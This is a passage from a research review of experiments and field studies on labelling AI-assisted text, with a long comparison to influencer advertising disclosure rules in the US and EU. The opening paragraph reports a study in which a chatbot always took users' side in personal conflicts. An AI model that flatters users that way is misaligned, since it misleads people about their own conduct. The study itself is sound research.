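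A warning that lowers trust may not change what people do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner stating that the chatbot was AI and not human had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong reduced moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. But participants remained about as convinced that they were in the right, and were no more willing to apologise or make amends. The experiment does not rule out a small effect, and it measured willingness to apologise rather than actual apologies.

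Trust can also rise without any change in behaviour. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found that people considered AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but their donations did not differ whether they had talked to an AI, a human or nobody. Ratings of an adviser are therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do, yet many studies of labelled advice collect only ratings. In *Me vs. the machine?*, for example, participants rated the same ChatGPT advice as less effective when they knew its source, and were less inclined to recommend it to others, but the study did not measure whether anyone followed it.

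*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,230 UK adults read answers to patients' questions about subjects such as giving up smoking. Participants were less willing to follow the advice if they believed that AI had written it, with or without a doctor's revisions. But when offered a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers, 19.3% saved it in the human group, 18.5% in the AI group and 22.9% in the AI-and-doctor group, and these differences were not significant. However, a person might save the link out of curiosity without following any of the service's advice.

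News readers may respond to a label by checking the story. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, participants could spend a token to see an article's source. They spent an average of 0.31 tokens per article with no disclosure, 0.42 with a one-line disclosure and 0.46 with a detailed one. After the session without disclosures, half said they would subscribe to the outlet, compared with 44% after one-line disclosures and 28% after detailed ones. Lawmakers arguably hope labels will prompt this extra checking. But the analysis covered only 34 people, the session without disclosures always came first, and interviewees cited interest in the topic more often than trust as their reason for checking.

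Clicks are even less informative in the CDC experiment, because participants clicked on a link for more information only 0.31 times on average out of four opportunities. The disclosure had no significant effect on clicks, but the estimate is compatible with the disclosure either halving or doubling the odds of a click.

### How far the results apply to AI-assisted text

The texts in these experiments ranged from wholly human-written to wholly AI-generated, regardless of their labels. AI generated the messages in Gallegos's experiment and the chatbot replies in Rauchfleisch's and Ibrahim's. Lin and Zhang's posts were AI rewrites of human-written articles. The CDC posts were, as far as the researchers knew, written entirely by people. The closest matches to AI-assisted text were the medical answers, which ChatGPT drafted and a doctor edited, and the news articles in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*,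 which ChatGPT reworked from published stories.

When everyone reads the same text, a label's effect depends mainly on what readers think the label means, and less on how the text was actually written. It is therefore more useful to compare labels for partial AI help with labels for full AI generation. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged comments, some attributed to AI alone and some to a human with AI assistance.

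| Experiment | Label for partial help | Compared with a label for full generation |
|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi | Definition: AI polished or drafted the article | No significant penalty remained |
| *Label Over Logic?* | Human with AI assistance | Rated 0.46 points higher |
| Long and colleagues | "Edited by AI" | No better for credibility |
| Reis and colleagues | AI answer revised by a doctor | No better for reliability or willingness to follow |

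The two experiments in which the partial label was no better were both about health, where readers may dislike any AI involvement. The wording could also explain the CDC result, because "edited by AI" doesn't mention a human, whereas Altay and Gilardi's definitions described the journalist's part. But it can't explain the result for the medical answers, because those participants knew that a doctor had revised them. So for a health agency, the EU's "AI modified" icon may be no better than "AI generated".

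The persuasion results probably apply least well to personal writing. Gallegos and colleagues tested messages that gave facts and arguments and named no author or institution. They expect that labels could reduce persuasion more if AI imitated more personal, human appeals. A columnist who describes her own illness and has a chatbot polish the draft is asking readers to believe her, and a label could make them wonder which details are hers. An AI-assisted work email that explains the reasons for a new schedule is closer to the tested messages, and its recipients can judge the reasons for themselves.

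None of these experiments gave people an AI-assisted message from a real sender, varied the label and recorded whether they acted on it. A health service could do this, for example, by sending patients the same vaccination reminder, randomly choosing who gets a labelled version, and counting the appointments each group books. If labelled reminders led to fewer bookings, the small losses of belief and learning would matter in practice. If bookings stayed the same, an agency could disclose AI help with little harm to public health, even if some patients thought less of the agency for using AI.

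## Field evidence on decisions with money at stake

People often back out of spending money on something when they learn beforehand that AI played a part in it. Field studies record what people buy, pledge or donate instead of asking them what they think, and the losses they measure can be far larger than opinion experiments would suggest.

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment on spoken rather than written messages. More than 6,200 customers were randomly assigned to receive a highly structured sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Purchases fell less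 when the disclosure came late and among customers with experience of AI.

A newer experiment found a much smaller loss. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, studied 11,000 drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform that used a voice chatbot to dispatch freight. Disclosing that the caller was a chatbot cut the drivers' response rate by about 11%.

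### Measuring the effect of a platform rule

Both experiments assigned people at random. When a platform makes everyone disclose AI use from a certain date, researchers have no random comparison group, so they often use difference-in-differences. This method compares the change in a group the rule affects with the change over the same period in a group it doesn't affect.

Suppose the typical AI project on a crowdfunding site raised $1,000 in the year before a disclosure rule and $540 in the year after. Over the same period, the amount raised by the typical project without AI fell 10%, from $800 to $720. Without the rule, the amount raised by the typical AI project would presumably have fallen 10% too, to $900. The estimated effect of the rule is therefore a 40% loss, from $900 to $540.

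The estimate is right only if outcomes in the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the rule. Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel before the rule took effect, but not whether they would have stayed parallel.

### Kickstarter's disclosure rule

In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) applied this method to Kickstarter, where people pledge money to creative projects, usually in return for the finished product. Creators set a funding goal and receive the money only if pledges reach it. On 29 August 2023, Kickstarter began requiring creators to declare whether and how they had used AI, for example in text, images, code or prototypes. The answers appear in a "Use of AI" section on the project's page.

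The study covers 35,832 projects that ended between August 2022 and August 2024. Creators did not have to disclose AI use before the rule, so Wang and Liang needed another way to identify earlier AI projects. They flagged any project whose title or description contained at least one of 132 terms: 75 established technical terms, 27 expressions from creators' own descriptions and 30 names of AI models. This flagged 14.9% of projects.

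Flagged and unflagged projects followed similar trends in the year before the rule. Afterwards, funds raised by flagged projects fell by 39.8% relative to unflagged projects, and their number of backers fell by 23.9%, so the average pledge must have shrunk by roughly a fifth. The typical project in the sample raised about $1,700 from 36 backers, so it would lose nearly $700 and about nine backers at these rates. Flagged projects became 5.7 percentage points less likely to reach their goals.

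### How creators worded the disclosure

The loss depended heavily on what creators disclosed and how. Wang and Liang had a language model rate how much of each project's main output AI had produced, how detailed the disclosure was, and how personal and honest it sounded. Separate software scored how positive the disclosure's tone was. Wang and Liang then compared projects from after the rule took effect, accounting for all four features at once.

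They also ran four online experiments to test whether the wording itself caused the differences. Participants read a real project with either its original disclosure or a version that ChatGPT had altered in one respect, then rated their willingness to pledge from 1 to 7.

| Feature of the disclosure | Funds raised on Kickstarter, compared with disclosures lacking the feature | Willingness to pledge, with and without the feature |
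|---|---|---|
| AI produced most of the output | 55% lower | 1.9 and 4.6 |
| Specific and detailed | About double | 4.8 and 3.2 |
| Personal and honest | About double | 4.3 and 2.7 |
| Very positive in tone | 40% lower | 3.2 and 4.6 |

The experiments agree with the Kickstarter data on every feature. This matters because creators who write careful disclosures may also run better projects, which could affect the Kickstarter results. The experiments also suggest reasons for the effects. Participants rated the creator's competence at 2.6 when AI did most of the work and 5.8 when it did little. An enthusiastic disclosure made them suspect "AI washing", which means exaggerating a product's use of AI, and that suspicion made the creator seem less competent.

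All the participants saw some disclosure, so the experiments can't show whether disclosing AI use is worse than saying nothing. The pledges were also hypothetical. Wang and Liang left out 52 of the 318 participants because they hadn't perceived the altered feature as intended, though including them gave similar results.

### Weak points in the Kickstarter estimate

The 39.8% loss is an average over all flagged projects, most of which probably disclosed nothing, although Wang and Liang describe it as a loss to projects that disclosed AI use. After the rule, 1,220 projects disclosed AI use, and the keywords flagged 1,185 of them. If the flagged share stayed near 14.9%, there were about 3,000 flagged projects in that period, so only about four in ten disclosed. Some of the others may have hidden their AI use, as a self-interested sender would where detection is unlikely. Others, such as a novel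 about machine learning, may have had no AI use to disclose.

If the rule hurt only the projects that disclosed, those projects must have lost about 73% for flagged projects as a group to lose 39.8%. Wang and Liang's check on the keywords gives a similar figure. They matched the 1,220 disclosing projects with similar ones from before the rule, did the same for projects that disclosed nothing, and compared the changes. Disclosing projects lost 63% of their funds and 47% of their backers. Disclosure could therefore account for the whole fall. However, the creators of the earlier projects may not have used AI. If backers like AI-made projects less, some of the 63% is a reaction to the work and would have happened without disclosure.

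The rule may also have changed who launches projects. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* finds that creators on one Chinese art platform became less active after it launched an AI image generator, while creators on another became more active after it banned AI artwork. On Kickstarter, talented creators who could manage without AI may have stopped using it, leaving weaker projects in the AI group. Wang and Liang account for each creator's past successes, funding goal and use of video, but they can't observe talent or effort directly. Comparing projects by the same creators before and after the rule would be a stronger test.

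The main limit of the Kickstarter evidence for AI-assisted text is that a Kickstarter disclosure covers the project as well as the words describing it. Someone who won't back a card game with AI illustrations may object to the cards rather than the pitch, whereas a resident reading a labelled notice about roadworks has no product to reject. The Kickstarter loss is therefore probably larger than the loss from labelling text alone.

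### Labels on letters, reviews and advertisements

Fundraising letters are a closer match, because the reader has only the text. In *AI helps until you say it does*, Niu, Wang and colleagues compared letters written by people, letters written by AI, AI letters edited by people, and human letters edited by AI. Without disclosure, all of them increased donations by similar amounts. When readers learned that AI had written or edited a letter, any remaining gain was too small to detect. On this evidence, a charity worker who has a chatbot tidy her own appeal would lose about as much by disclosing it as one who has the chatbot write everything. The persuasion knowledge model predicts this kind of resistance to a charity's appeal.

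A label sometimes seems to make a text more convincing. Choi, Ghose and colleagues (*When AI Disclosure Backfires*) ran an experiment with 152,634 users of an Asian car-sales site between November 2024 and August 2025. Some users saw short summaries, either balanced or only positive, of other buyers' reviews. The summaries were labeled "AI-Generated" or "Human Editor-Generated", or had no label.

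With balanced summaries, the AI label raised the rate of requests for a dealer appointment from 2.51% to 2.97%, but purchases fell from 70 to 38 in groups of about 22,000 users. Choi and colleagues think readers credited the AI with processing many reviews, so they took both the strengths and the weaknesses more seriously. In their view, the strengths made a car worth a visit, but the weaknesses frightened buyers who had to commit around $62,000. With positive summaries, purchases were almost the same with the AI label (87) as without it (85).

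If this explanation is right, the label hurt the site but not necessarily buyers, some of whom may have avoided a car they would have regretted buying. But the numbers are small. Holtz (2026), in *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, praises the experiment but points out that with so many groups, some differences could arise by chance. He also doubts the pattern is general, because it appears in only a couple of groups.

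Studies of advertisements have had contradictory results. For *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT-Aided Ads?*, He, Huang and Meng posted shampoo advertisements on Weibo in June and July 2023, some with an opening line crediting ChatGPT. Compared with the same text without that line, advertisements drew 48.1% more responses, such as clicks and likes, when the line credited ChatGPT alone and 30.6% more when it credited people and ChatGPT together. The increase came mainly from people clicking to read more, which suggests curiosity about a tool that was then new. Weibo banned such labels a few days into the experiment, so only 82 labelled posts ran.

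The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports a field test in which disclosing AI's part in visual advertisements lowered the click-through rate by about 31.5%. By contrast, EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn't the problem for most consumers* describes a study of 900 Americans in which four kinds of AI label on video advertisements caused no significant fall in liking, memory or choice of brand. The two findings don't directly contradict each other because the media differ, but clicks in a real market may reveal a loss that people in a study don't report.

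### Games, social media and job applications

Data from platforms are harder to interpret when creators decide whether to label. The games store Steam has required developers to disclose generative AI since January 2024. According to *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026), about 20% of games released in 2025 disclosed it, and the median disclosing game in the paper's sample had 85.9% positive reviews, about the usual rate for independent games. *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic, 2026) found more criticism of AI in the negative reviews of disclosing games. But players who avoid a game because of its label don't review it, so review data can leave out lost sales, the main cost of disclosure.

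*Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026) reports that developers on Steam get no credit for disclosing AI audio if players can see signs of AI in the artwork. A writer who discloses only "help with grammar" in a text that reads like a chatbot's may face the same reaction.

The evidence on social media is mixed. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites two 2026 studies in which engagement fell for AI-labelled content, while *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found no significant difference on TikTok between labelled and unlabelled AI posts. A randomized trial would give a clearer answer. Deng and Qian (2026), in *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags*, registered one on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, with four kinds of label and a control group.

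Most field research on hiring measures AI's involvement rather than its disclosure. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabarian and Henkel with 70,884 job applications. It reports that applicants assigned to an AI interviewer were more likely to get an offer, start work and stay at first than those with a human interviewer, although human recruiters still made the decisions. People evidently don't always reject AI when a job is at stake. In *Better Together* (2025), however, only about a quarter of invited applicants completed an AI interview. It took 30 to 40 minutes, so the others may have minded the time more than the AI.

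*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) studied the effects of giving applicants on the job site Freelancer an AI tool for writing cover letters. Employers came to rely less on the letters, though the study found no effect on overall hiring or wages. Knowing that any applicant may have used AI can thus lead employers to give less weight to every letter, including those written without it.

A direct test of disclosure would vary what the employer knows about each applicant. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) used this design in an experiment with 450 workers hired on the freelance site Upwork to sort images. The experiment varied whether the person assessing them for further work could see how often they had followed an AI's recommendations. The same method would work for cover letters.

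### Why spending can respond more than opinions

In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, an AI label is unlikely to have removed more than about 18% of a message's effect on opinions, yet disclosure eliminated the whole gain from the fundraising letters. Part of the gap between opinion and field studies arises because a small change in attitude can cause a large percentage drop in rare purchases. Suppose willingness to buy follows a bell curve and only the keenest 2% of people buy. A label that lowers everyone's willingness by 0.2 standard deviations, about as much as labels lowered belief in AI-generated images, would cut the share of buyers to 1.2%, a loss of 40%. If half of people would have bought, the same shift would lose only 16% of buyers.

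The effect of disclosure probably also depends on what people lose by walking away. A Kickstarter backer with a slight doubt can pick another project, and a customer can hang up on a sales call without losing anything he wanted. A truck driver who ignores a call about freight may lose income, which could be why disclosure hurt results much less there. The two chatbot experiments measured different things several years apart, so this comparison is only suggestive.

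A backer also has to guess whether a stranger will deliver, so a label that makes the creator seem less competent weakens the backer's main evidence.

By this reasoning, the field results apply better to job applications than to public warnings. An employer with 200 cover letters loses almost nothing by rejecting one and knows little about its writer. A resident who reads a boil-water notice labelled as partly written by AI has no other notice to choose, and she could become ill if she ignores it.

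## The record of advertising disclosure rules

Senders who disclose AI help can lose trust, donations and sales, so many will be tempted to keep quiet. Laws on AI disclosure have a short record, but the rules for paid posts on social media are older and deal with a similar temptation. An influencer, who earns money by posting about products to a large following, knows when a brand has paid for her post. Her readers may think less of the post if they learn this, but they will rarely find out unless she tells them.

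### US rules and cases

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began with a principle it already applied to older media, that people should be able to recognise an advertisement. In December 2015, the FTC (2015) adopted a policy statement on native advertising, which is paid content that looks like the unpaid content around it. Under the statement, an advertisement is deceptive if its format misleads people about its commercial nature, for example by implying that someone other than the advertiser is behind it. The FTC's Endorsement Guides call for clear disclosure of any "material connection" between a brand and a person who recommends it, such as payment, a free product or a family relationship.

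In an early case, from March 2015, the retailer Lord & Taylor gave a paisley dress to 50 fashion influencers and paid each between $1,000 and $4,000 to post a photo of themselves wearing it. The company approved every post in advance and required tags naming the store and the collection, but it did not require the influencers to say they were paid, and none did. It also paid for an article in the online magazine *Nylon* that looked like ordinary journalism. According to the FTC, the influencers' posts reached 11.4 million Instagram users in two days, and the dress quickly sold out. Lord & Taylor settled with the FTC in 2016 and paid no fine, but it promised to make its influencers disclose payment and to monitor them.

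In April 2017, FTC staff wrote to more than 90 influencers and marketers, the first time they had approached influencers directly. The FTC told them to put disclosures where readers would see them without clicking "more". In September, staff sent warning letters to 21 of those influencers, and the FTC announced its first case against individual influencers, two men who had advertised CSGO Lotto, a website their own company ran.

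A short guide, *Disclosures 101 for Social Media Influencers*, followed in November 2019. Orrick's *FTC offers guidance for social media influencer disclosures* (2019), a law firm's summary, lists the guide's main demands: influencers should use simple words and put the disclosure on the picture, say it in the video or repeat it throughout a livestream. The guide also says that people who bought a product and like it don't need to say they have no link to the brand. Readers therefore have to infer from the lack of a disclosure that a recommendation is genuine, just as they may infer from a missing AI label that a person wrote the text.

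The largest payment came from Teami, which sold teas and skincare products through celebrities on Instagram. FTC staff warned the company about its disclosures in April 2018. A month later Teami adopted a written policy that told paid influencers to disclose the connection above the "more" button. The FTC alleged that many of their posts broke the policy, even though contracts often required Teami to approve the posts first. In 2020, Teami agreed to a judgment of $15.2 million, equal to its total sales of the products in question. The FTC suspended the judgment on payment of $1 million because the company couldn't afford more. The FTC also sent warning letters to ten influencers, including the rapper Cardi B. The case also involved false health claims, such as the claim that a tea could fight cancer, so the $1 million is a poor guide to what a company would pay for missing disclosures alone.

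In 2023, the FTC revised its Endorsement Guides and added a new definition of "clearly and conspicuously".

Most influencers faced very little risk of punishment for failing to disclose. Ershov, He and Seiler (2025) note in *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?* that the FTC had not fined a single influencer. It learned of violations mainly from consumer complaints, which tend to concern famous people, and the platforms made no systematic effort to find hidden advertisements. Such a system gives a self-interested influencer almost no reason to disclose, because disclosure pays only if C < d × P, where C is its cost, d is the chance of detection and P is the penalty. Suppose a label would have cost one of Lord & Taylor's influencers $500 in lower fees. With a fine of $10,000, she would do better to disclose once the chance of detection passed 5%. If the worst outcome were a letter,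 she might not disclose even if detection were certain.

Regulators can investigate paid posts more easily than AI writing. A payment usually leaves a contract and a bank record, and one brand may pay for dozens of posts, so a single case can cover all of them. Someone who drafts a newsletter with a chatbot may leave only a chat history, which she can delete.

### EU rules and the check of 576 influencers

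In the EU, consumer law requires influencers to disclose any promotion that earns them money or other benefits. The main law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which some national authorities enforce much more actively than others. The Digital Services Act, which has applied to all online platforms since February 2024, also requires influencers to declare commercial content when they upload it.

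That month, the European Commission and authorities in 22 member states, Norway and Iceland published a joint check of 576 influencers. Of these, 97% had posted commercial content, but only 20% systematically disclosed it as advertising. The authorities marked 358 (62%) for further investigation. The results are in *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities* from ICPEN, a network of consumer protection agencies.

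The check counted influencers rather than posts, so its results don't show that 80% of advertisements had no label. An influencer who labelled nine advertisements out of ten would presumably have counted as failing to disclose "systematically". Two-thirds of the influencers had more than 100,000 followers. Regulators have more reason to watch large accounts than small ones, so the influencers checked may have complied better than influencers in general.

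### Estimating hidden sponsorship

The non-disclosure rate is the share of messages that should carry a disclosure and don't. To measure it, researchers have to count undeclared advertisements. Ershov and colleagues did this for Twitter (now X), using posts from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned any of 268 brands with large followings there. About 773,000 posts had a disclosure such as "#ad", and 100.7 million had none.

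The team trained software to tell paid posts from unpaid ones by their wording. They used disclosed advertisements as examples of paid posts, assuming that hidden advertisements read much the same. As examples of unpaid posts, they chose undisclosed posts that contained a common casual phrase, such as "last night" or "laugh out loud", and none of the most common advertising phrases, such as "use code". They then deleted all these phrases from the posts so the software had to learn from the remaining words.

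On posts it hadn't seen before, the software correctly recognised 91.8% of the unpaid examples and 89.2% of the paid ones. It then classified 24% of the other 97 million undisclosed posts as paid. Some of these were mistakes, because the software also wrongly flags 8.2% of unpaid posts. If s is the true share of paid posts, then

0.892s + 0.082(1 − s) = 0.24

which makes s about 0.195. Adding the unpaid training examples back in lowers the share to 18.8%, or nearly 19 million hidden advertisements. Since only 773,000 advertisements carried a disclosure, the non-disclosure rate is 96.1%.

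Ershov and colleagues tested the result by training two more versions of the software. The second version used a random selection of undisclosed posts as its "unpaid" examples. Some of these were hidden advertisements, so the software learned to treat some advertising language as normal and found fewer advertisements. Its estimate was 81.7%, which they consider a lower bound. The third version, trained on ChatGPT's judgements of which posts were paid, gave 97.4%.

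These similar percentages imply very different numbers of hidden advertisements, about 3.5 million for the lower bound, 19 million for the main estimate and 29 million for the ChatGPT version. The undisclosed share stays above 80% in every case because influencers disclosed so few posts. The evidence that most paid posts were undisclosed is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular number of them.

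The weakest part of the main estimate is its correction for mistakes. The unpaid test posts all contained casual phrases, so they were probably easier to recognise than ordinary unpaid posts, even with those phrases removed. If the software wrongly flagged 20% of ordinary unpaid posts instead of 8.2%, there would be about 5.6 million hidden advertisements and the rate would be 88%. If it wrongly flagged 24%, mistakes alone would explain every flag. Even the lower bound holds only if disclosed advertisements sound at least as commercial as hidden ones. Without payment records, no method based on wording can distinguish a paid post from an enthusiastic customer's post that reads like an advertisement.

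People who post affiliate links earn a commission on sales, so the link alone shows that a post is commercial, whatever its wording. Ershov and colleagues cite a study by Mathur and others, which found that 93.0% of YouTube videos and 95.4% of Pinterest posts with such links had no disclosure.

Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues (2024) compared four countries in *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram*. They collected about a million posts by 400 influencers, 100 each from Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and the US, and trained similar software on the disclosed advertisements in each country.

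| Influencers' country | Disclosed advertisements | Estimated hidden advertisements | Non-disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1,700 | 22,300 | 93% |
| US | 5,600 | 39,500 | 88% |
| Brazil | 10,300 | 57,000 | 85% |
| Germany | 17,200 | 4,800 | 22% |

The software may have missed many hidden advertisements. Law students judged 36.8% of a sample of undisclosed posts by American influencers to be advertisements, whereas the software flagged about 14% of all such posts. If the students were right and their sample was typical, the US rate of nondisclosure would be about 95%, almost the same as the rate on Twitter. But people also make mistakes. When Ershov and colleagues removed the disclosures from advertisements and showed them to Twitter users, 34% of the users failed to identify them as sponsored.

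Influencers disclosed so rarely that readers could infer almost nothing from a missing label. On the main Twitter estimate, 19.4% of all posts mentioning the brands were advertisements. Among posts with no disclosure, the share was still 18.8%, so a reader who assumed these posts were unpaid would have been wrong almost one time in five.

### Vague words and hidden notices

Many influencers who did disclose used words that readers could misunderstand. In the EU check, 38% of influencers did not use the platforms' own labels, such as Instagram's "paid partnership" notice. Some wrote "collaboration" (16%) or "partnership" (15%) instead, or thanked the brand (11%). In its 2017 letters, the FTC had already rejected "#sp", "#partner" and "Thanks" followed by a brand's name, because many consumers wouldn't understand that the post was an advertisement. Such wording lets influencers claim to have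 been open while telling most readers very little. A newsletter that thanks "our digital tools" could also claim to have disclosed its use of AI without making that use clear to most readers.

Influencers also put disclosures where few people would look. Instagram shows only the first lines of a long caption, so a disclosure at the end stays hidden until someone taps "more". Only 34% of the profiles in the EU check made the disclosure visible without an extra step like this. Bertaglia and colleagues found that hashtags usually came at the end of the caption, and that captions on disclosed advertisements were nearly twice as long as others, which pushed the hashtags further out of sight. The FTC warned that readers may also skip a disclosure placed among other hashtags.

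It is hard to tell how much of this was deliberate. Teami said it had instructed its influencers not to hide the disclosure, so ignorance is a weak excuse in their case. Others may just have followed the common habit of putting hashtags last. When the FTC's guidance of late 2019 called for disclosures at the beginning of a post, only 9 of the 268 brands in the Twitter study clearly changed where they put them.

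Influencers who don't use a platform's label sometimes disclose their advertisements in another way. German influencers used Instagram's label on only 3% of their disclosed advertisements, compared with 31% in Brazil, but they typically began the caption with a plain word for "advertisement", as German courts preferred. Bertaglia and colleagues suggest that some influencers avoid the "paid partnership" label because it seems to exclude posts made in return for free products.

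The EU's AI rules close some of these gaps on paper by providing standard icons and banning late or buried notices. But the wording problem remains, because a publisher may choose the basic "AI" icon, the vaguest of the three.

### More labels, but also more advertising

The effects of stricter enforcement can be tested by comparing Germany with Spain, which had no similar rules for social media. In October 2016, Germany's state media authorities announced that the existing advertising rules applied to social media and explained how to comply. The law didn't change, but many court cases followed. In 2017, for example, a fitness YouTuber had to pay more than €10,000 for failing to label a video as advertising.

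Ershov and Mitchell (2025), in *The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media*, compared the two countries by difference-in-differences, the method used in the Kickstarter study. They found that disclosure rose substantially in Germany. But sponsored content also rose by 12%, and sponsored posts made up a larger share of the undisclosed content that followers saw.

Ershov and Mitchell (2021), a working paper, matched about 600 German influencers with about 560 Spanish ones who had similar topics, posting habits and audiences before the change. Four kinds of software, trained on disclosed German advertisements from 2018, estimated which other posts were sponsored. The share of posts with a disclosure rose by 9.1 percentage points, from about 5%. The estimated share of all posts that were sponsored rose by 3.4 to 7.6 points, depending on the software, and the number of posts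 per influencer hardly changed.

A rough calculation with one of the four programs suggests that the number of hidden advertisements per 100 posts stayed about the same after the change. Before it, about 95 of every 100 posts had no disclosure, and 26.9% of those were sponsored, which makes 25.5 hidden advertisements. Afterwards, about 86 had no disclosure and 29.1% of those were sponsored, which makes 25. The extra advertisements were therefore disclosed ones. Two of the other programs give similar results, while the fourth suggests a rise from about 13 hidden advertisements to 16. Followers who relied on the absence of a label were slightly worse off than before, because a higher proportion of undisclosed posts were advertisements.

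One possible reason, which Mitchell offers in Rotman Insights Hub's *When ad transparency backfires*, is that posts attract less engagement when people know they are advertisements, so advertisers may need more of them to get the same attention. Likes per post did fall in Germany, by 483 on average. The working paper compares this with the earlier average of 769, which makes it a fall of more than half. That exaggerates the fall, because Instagram was growing quickly and likes would have risen without the rule. The fall is about 29% of the average across the whole sample, which was 1,651.

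A second reason is that labels on some advertisements make the hidden ones more credible. Ershov and Mitchell build a model in which followers judge an undisclosed post by its words. Suppose every advertisement contains the word "sale", and of 100 posts with this word, 80 are paid and 20 are genuine tips. A follower should give each post a 20% chance of being genuine. If a rule then leads influencers to label half of the paid posts, 60 posts remain unlabelled, of which 40 are paid, so the chance that an unlabelled post is genuine rises to 33%. Hidden advertisements therefore get more attention than before, while labelled ones get little.

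Whether influencers gain more from advertising overall depends on how strongly followers respond to the chance that a post is genuine. If likes are proportional to that chance, each hidden advertisement gets 1.67 times as many likes as before. But if the labelled half get none, the average advertisement gets only 0.83 times as many, so influencers should advertise less. If likes instead rise with the square of that chance, the average advertisement gets 1.39 times as many, so influencers have a reason to advertise more.

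The evidence for this mechanism is thin. In Germany, hidden advertisements went from getting 0.73 times as many likes as unpaid posts to about 1.04 times as many, according to one program. But according to the other three programs, the ratio rose by between 0.01 and 0.11, and one of those results was far from statistically significant.

Ershov and Mitchell also discuss a model by Fainmesser and Galeotti in which labels let followers skip advertisements. Followers then mind frequent advertising less, so influencers post more of it. In this model, the extra advertising does followers less harm, but only if influencers disclose all of it.

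The estimated 12% increase may be too high. The software learned from German advertisements written after the change, so it may have been better at recognising these than older or Spanish ones. Ershov and Mitchell also used a fixed list of words associated with advertising, such as "promo code" and brand names, which does not favour one period. By that measure, the sponsored share rose by only 1.9 percentage points from 45.2%, an increase of about 4%. The study gives good evidence that the rules increased disclosure and did not reduce advertising, but weaker evidence that they caused a large increase in advertising.

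Disclosure rules might affect AI writing in the same way, since writers also gain more from hiding a chatbot's help once readers trust unlabelled text more. The argument about needing more posts to get the same attention also applies to AI, because a chatbot makes extra posts very easy to write.

### How labels affected readers

A label can't change the mind of someone who doesn't notice or understand it. In *Going Native* (2016), Wojdynski and Evans showed 242 people a native advertisement in the form of a news article and varied the position and wording of the disclosure. Only 17 recognised it as advertising. More did so when the label said "advertising" or "sponsored" than when it was vaguer, and when it appeared in the middle or at the end of the article instead of at the top. Those who recognised the advertisement usually thought less of it.

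Labeling a message as an advertisement can help the advertiser. In *Does Advertising Serve as a Signal?*, Sahni and Nair (2020) ran an experiment with about 200,000 users of a restaurant-search app in Asia. Some users saw restaurants' paid listings labeled as advertisements, and others saw the same listings without the label. The label increased calls to the restaurants by 77%. Sahni and Nair attribute this to people taking paid advertising as a sign of quality, since a bad restaurant gains little by paying to attract customers who won't return. Consistent with this explanation, the effect was larger for restaurants with few ratings, which users knew less about.

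Ershov and Mitchell point out that an influencer's post is different, since it comes from an intermediary whose advice is valuable partly because it seems independent. A restaurant, by contrast, loses nothing by admitting that it pays for its own listing. An AI label is even less likely to signal confidence. An advertisement can do so because it costs money, whereas AI makes a message cheaper to produce.

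Disclosure has had mixed results for influencers. Ershov and colleagues cite studies in which it reduced trust in influencers or led them to lose followers, and others in which it increased engagement for some of them. Bertaglia and colleagues found that disclosed advertisements got slightly more engagement than hidden ones, with an average of 56,300 likes and comments compared with 52,000. Unpaid posts did better than both in Germany, the Netherlands and the US. This suggests that followers dislike advertisements whether or not they are labelled, but the comparison isn't an experiment. Very popular influencers, such as the Brazilian singer Anitta, produced much of the engagement with disclosed advertisements, and their followers might have responded to anything they posted.

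Disclosure can also change how senders behave. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high, and in one group the people making the estimates were told about this conflict of interest. Advisers whose conflict was disclosed exaggerated even more than those whose conflict stayed secret. The people who were told became more sceptical, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than people who weren't told.

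Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to offset the scepticism they expect, or may feel that disclosure has given them permission, because the other person now knows what to expect. The second explanation fits AI writing better. A press officer who has put an "AI generated" icon above a notice may feel less need to check the streets and times in it. She also has a formal reason to think this way, because Article 50 of the EU rule requires either a review or a label. An editor short of time can comply by adding the icon and skipping the review, although other laws may still make the publisher responsible for mistakes.

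The experiment overstates the danger in one respect, because its advisers earned money from other people's errors. A health agency earns nothing by publishing a wrong boil-water notice. The risk for AI-assisted text is carelessness more than exaggeration, so a good test would measure how many errors writers leave in a chatbot's draft when they know it will be labeled.

### Where compliance was highest

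Influencers disclosed most in Germany. The Netherlands is the best comparison, because the same EU rules against unfair practices apply there, but Dutch courts had not yet dealt with influencers when Bertaglia and colleagues wrote. They estimate non-disclosure rates of 22% in Germany and 93% in the Netherlands. The two countries differ in other ways too, such as influencers' access to legal advice. But disclosure in Germany rose sharply around the time of the 2016 announcement and the first fines, with no similar change in Spain, so enforcement is the most likely cause.

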